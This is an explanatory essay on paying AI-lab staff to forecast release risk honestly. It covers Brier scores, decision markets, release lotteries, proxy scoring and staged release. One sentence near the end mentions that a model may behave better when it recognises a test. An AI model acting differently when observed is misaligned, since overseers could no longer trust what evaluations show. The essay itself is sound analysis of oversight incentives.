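They can, but only partly. A lab can set bonuses so that honest forecasts earn the most if it will see the outcome whatever the forecast. But when a high estimate stops the release, nobody learns whether the estimate was right, and an ordinary accuracy bonus then pays staff to understate the risk. The eight-step protocol outlined earlier has the same gap. If an estimate above 20% permanently blocked a model's release, the registry would never have an outcome to score the estimate against.

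### The Brier score

A scoring rule rewards a forecaster according to how close the stated probability came to the outcome. The best known is the quadratic score, or Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts. In one version, a forecaster who states a probability r earns

reward = 1 − (r − x)²

where x is 1 if the incident happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 10% earns 0.99 if nothing happens and 0.19 if there is an incident. For a forecaster who believes the true chance is p, the average works out as

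expected reward = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The forecaster's answer, r, does not affect p(1 − p). The last term is zero only when r equals p, so any other answer lowers the expected reward. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, call a rule "strictly proper" if only an honest answer gets the highest expected score.

Some scoring formulas look sensible but reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. If the lab subtracts the error from 1, rather than the squared error, a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% expects a score of 0.82 for reporting 10% and 0.90 for reporting 0%.

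### When a high estimate cancels the release

Suppose a lab cancels any release with an estimated risk above 5% and pays the Brier reward only for models it releases. A forecaster believes the next model has a 10% chance of causing an incident.

| Stated risk | Expected reward if the outcome always arrives | Expected reward under the lab's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9000 | 0.9000 |
| 5% | 0.9075 | 0.9075 |
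| 10% (honest) | 0.9100 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.9000 | 0 |

A forecaster who answers honestly earns nothing, while one who says 5% can expect 0.9075. Even a forecaster who is 90% sure of an incident can expect 0.1875 from saying 5%. The bonus alone creates this bias, since nobody in the example wants the launch for its own sake.

The lab can partly fix this by paying a flat fee for cancelled models. Suppose the fee is 0.9525, the amount an honest forecaster expects to earn at exactly 5%. Someone who believes the risk is 10% then earns more by stopping the release (0.9525) than they would expect from allowing it (0.9075), while someone who believes it is 4% expects more from honestly allowing it (0.9616). The lab now gets the right decision, but it learns little about the models it cancels, because forecasts of 6% and 60% earn the same fee. It would also never catch an error by a forecaster who calls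 every model too risky.

### Decision markets

In *My Best Idea* (2026), the economist Robin Hanson dates his proposal for decision markets to 25 April 1996. Traders bet on what would happen under each option, and the decision-maker uses the prices to choose. Bets on the options not chosen are void.

Chen and colleagues show how paying forecasters for accuracy can reward a lie when the forecast decides what happens. A company is choosing between solar and wind power, and the market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If the expert reports both forecasts honestly, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because they didn't change the wind forecast. If the expert is honest about solar but claims that wind is hopeless, the company picks solar, the worse investment,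 and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

Othman and Sandholm were the first to analyse this problem formally. They studied a decision-maker who always takes the option with the highest reported chance of success, as Chen and Kash (2011) explain in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*. A suitable score can make a single expert honest about the option taken, but not about the others. In a market with several experts, no score guarantees honesty even about the option taken.

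Honest conditional forecasts can mislead as well. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* discusses an experiment with two coins. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B had a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and was otherwise one that always lands tails. Traders knew they would learn which kind B was before the market closed, and that the organiser would then flip the higher-priced coin. They bid B well above A because B would be flipped only if it turned out to be the coin that always lands heads.

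A lab could make the same mistake with a model that has a 10% risk. Suppose a final test will split such models evenly into those with a 2% risk, which pass, and those with an 18% risk, which fail. If the lab releases only models that pass, "2% if released" is an accurate forecast. But executives who read it as the model's present risk might skip the test. Hanson's remedy is to let people who have the decision-maker's information trade, and to decide immediately after the forecast, before new information arrives.

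### Giving every option a chance

Chen, Kash and colleagues proved in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a decision market can make honest forecasting the single best strategy for every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The organiser must then divide each score by the chance the chosen option had of being picked.

Suppose the lab promises to release one in every 100 models with an estimate above 5%, chosen by lottery, and multiplies the reward for those models by 100. The forecaster who believes 10% and says so will usually earn nothing. But if the lottery picks the model, the forecaster gets 99 if there is no incident and 19 if there is one, or 91 on average. The expected reward is therefore

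0.01 × 91 = 0.91

This beats the 0.9075 for saying 5%. The division cancels out the forecaster's influence on the decision, so only accuracy matters.

The proof assumes that forecasters care about their average reward but not how much it varies, have no other stake in the decision, and don't sacrifice one forecast to profit from a later one. They must also trust that each option really can be chosen in the lottery, a condition that *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) states explicitly.

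*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes one way to avoid the lottery. People report at the same time without seeing one another's answers, so none of them knows what the decision will be. Under some technical conditions, that uncertainty can replace deliberate randomness. Lab forecasters who submit their forecasts separately would also be somewhat uncertain about the decision, but much less so if they had all seen the same alarming test result.

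### Shares instead of lotteries

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer asked what a decision-maker can learn from an expert without choosing by lottery. The expert recommends an option, the decision-maker follows the recommendation, and the expert's pay depends on the result. They proved that such pay can reward the expert for honestly reporting which option is best and how valuable it is on average, but not for honestly reporting anything more detailed.

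An expert who is rewarded for accurately predicting the results of their own recommendation will recommend whatever is easiest to predict. Suppose a forecaster recommends one of two models and receives the Brier reward for predicting whether it will cause an incident. The expected reward is 0.9616 if they recommend a model with a 4% risk of causing an incident, but 1 if they recommend a model that is certain to cause one.

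The solution is to give the expert shares in the project and no way to profit from its failure. Many lab employees already own shares in their company, but the value of those shares reflects the profits from a release and only a small part of the harm to everyone else. It also can't fall below zero, however bad the disaster. To apply the theorem, a lab would need shares that lose value when the public is harmed, which nobody issues.

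### Forecasters who want the release

The assumption that forecasters have no other stake fails for staff who own shares. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who prefer one decision, with payments that compensate them for what they lose if the decision goes the other way. If a launch would add $50,000 to the value of an employee's shares, the lab would pay the employee $50,000 if it cancelled the launch. But the lab would also have to put a dollar value on promotions, reputation and loyalty to colleagues.

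*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) keeps the forecaster's stake in approval and raises the approval threshold instead. In its model, the forecaster receives an accuracy score whether or not the project goes ahead. Suppose the decision-maker wants to approve projects with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the forecaster on the scale of the Brier score. A forecaster who believes 40% but reports 70% worsens their expected score by exactly that much (0.3² = 0.09). If the threshold is set at 70%, forecasters who believe 50% will exaggerate and get approval, while those who believe 30% won't, because exaggerating would hurt their score by more than approval is worth. Every decision is therefore right, even though some forecasts are exaggerated.

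A 5% risk limit leaves almost no room for a stricter bar to work. If a forecaster believes the risk is 5%, claiming 0% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0025, which is $250 if the full accuracy bonus is $100,000. When a launch is worth more than $250 to the forecaster, no stricter bar can reliably separate safe models from dangerous ones under the Brier score. A logarithmic score would work in theory because its penalty is unlimited when an event forecast as impossible happens, but no employer could collect that penalty.

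Forecasters could also compete for rewards. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) studies zero-sum scores, in which one forecaster gains what the other loses. Suppose each forecaster is paid their own Brier reward minus the other's. Two equally good forecasters then expect zero from a release and get zero from a cancellation, so the payment gives neither a reason to prefer the release. The scheme fails if both own shares in the lab and understate the risk together.

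### Why a lab can't release dangerous models by lottery

A company can sometimes accept the second-best power source. But a lab that used a lottery would occasionally release a model its own forecasters considered dangerous, just to keep the forecasters' incentives right. If such a model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the lab releases one in 100, each model it meant to stop still adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, which the people at risk would not have agreed to.

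A rarer lottery is safer but more expensive. At one chance in 10,000, the lab would have to multiply the reward by 10,000, and Chen and colleagues show that the worst-case cost grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. The lab's promise to follow the lottery would also not be credible. If the lottery picked a model that everyone feared, executives would probably refuse to release it, and rightly so. Forecasters who expected the refusal would go back to forecasting 5%.

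In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests a less disruptive lottery that randomly rejects about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. A lab could safely hold back one in 20 of the models it had approved. That would improve estimates of what happens without a release, but the lab needs to know what would have happened with a release.

### What could a lab score instead?

The most practical substitute is a test result that is available whether or not the lab releases the model. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes scoring forecasters on a proxy that anyone can verify and that is correlated with the real outcome. In the simplest version, the decision-maker has a private signal about one option. She scores forecasters on how well they predict that signal, then chooses without a lottery.

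At an AI lab, outside reviewers could look for ways past a model's filters and seal their findings. Forecasters would predict the findings, and the lab would score the predictions even if it cancelled the release. The accuracy bonus would no longer give forecasters a reason to favour release, though their shares in the lab still might.

A weak proxy also weakens the reward for honesty. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the proxy signal is right two times out of three. A forecaster who sees a 10% chance of a bad outcome should therefore predict a 63.3% chance of a good signal, and one who sees a 5% chance should predict 65%. Reporting a 10% risk as 5% lowers the forecaster's expected score by about 0.0003, a ninth of the drop if the forecast were scored against the real outcome.

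Test results also cover only what the testers tried, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Someone still has to estimate the chance of mass casualties from a result such as "reviewers got past the filters twice". No lab has data for that step, so a forecaster could predict every test result correctly and still be badly wrong about catastrophe.

A lab could also use a lottery to choose between options that both seem safe enough, such as two weeks or six weeks of extra testing. Forecasters would predict how many serious faults users will find after each delay, and the lab would divide their scores by the chance of the delay that was picked, as Chen and colleagues require. Because the lottery sets the delay, labs' tendency to test their most worrying models for longest wouldn't distort the comparison.

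This method covers only models that the lab has already decided to release, and it needs many of them. To distinguish a 15% fault rate from a 10% one with the usual statistical confidence, a lab would need roughly 700 releases with each delay. For catastrophes, the number would be impractically large.

Staged release produces real outcomes sooner and at lower risk. A lab might give a model to 1,000 approved users, then to 100,000, then to everyone, and score a forecast at each stage. This fits current practice, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun with selected organisations. But approved users are the people least likely to attempt an attack. Even if the lab picked its users at random and one person in 100,000 were a capable attacker, a first stage of 1,000 would have only about a 1% chance of including one. A first stage without incidents is weak evidence about rare misuse, and no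 evidence about dangers that arise inside the lab before anyone else has access. The original problem also returns at each stage, because a forecast that leads the lab to cancel the next stage can't be scored.

A year after cancelling a model, a lab could ask a panel of experts to estimate what would have happened. By then the panel might know how similar models had behaved and which safeguards had failed. The lab could then score a forecast of 60% differently from one of 6%, which it can't do with the flat fee.

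But forecasters would be predicting the panel's opinion. If they believed the risk was 10% and expected the panel to say 4%, they would earn most by saying 4%. Wang and Pfeiffer have a similar problem in a version of their method that rewards two people for agreeing with each other. They have to penalise automatic agreement and prevent collusion, and even then two people can share a mistake. Panel members are particularly likely to share mistakes about catastrophes, because they would have no past cases to learn from.

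### Bonuses and rare catastrophes

Even if a lab could observe every outcome, the Brier score would barely reward accuracy about very rare events. Suppose a forecaster believes that a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe but reports 1 in 100,000. The expected cost of the lie is

(0.001 − 0.00001)² = about 0.000001

With a $100,000 bonus, understating the danger a hundredfold costs the forecaster about ten cents. A $10 million bonus raises that only to about $10, so larger bonuses don't help much. And after a real catastrophe, there might be no company left to settle the bonus.

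Labs could still use accuracy bonuses for common, checkable events, such as test scores, filter bypasses and user-reported faults. For catastrophe estimates, fixed pay combined with the separation and outside review discussed earlier is safer. People on fixed pay can still be biased, as the flat-fee agents in Moore and colleagues' company-sale experiment were, but fixed pay doesn't reward them for saying 5% when they believe 10%.
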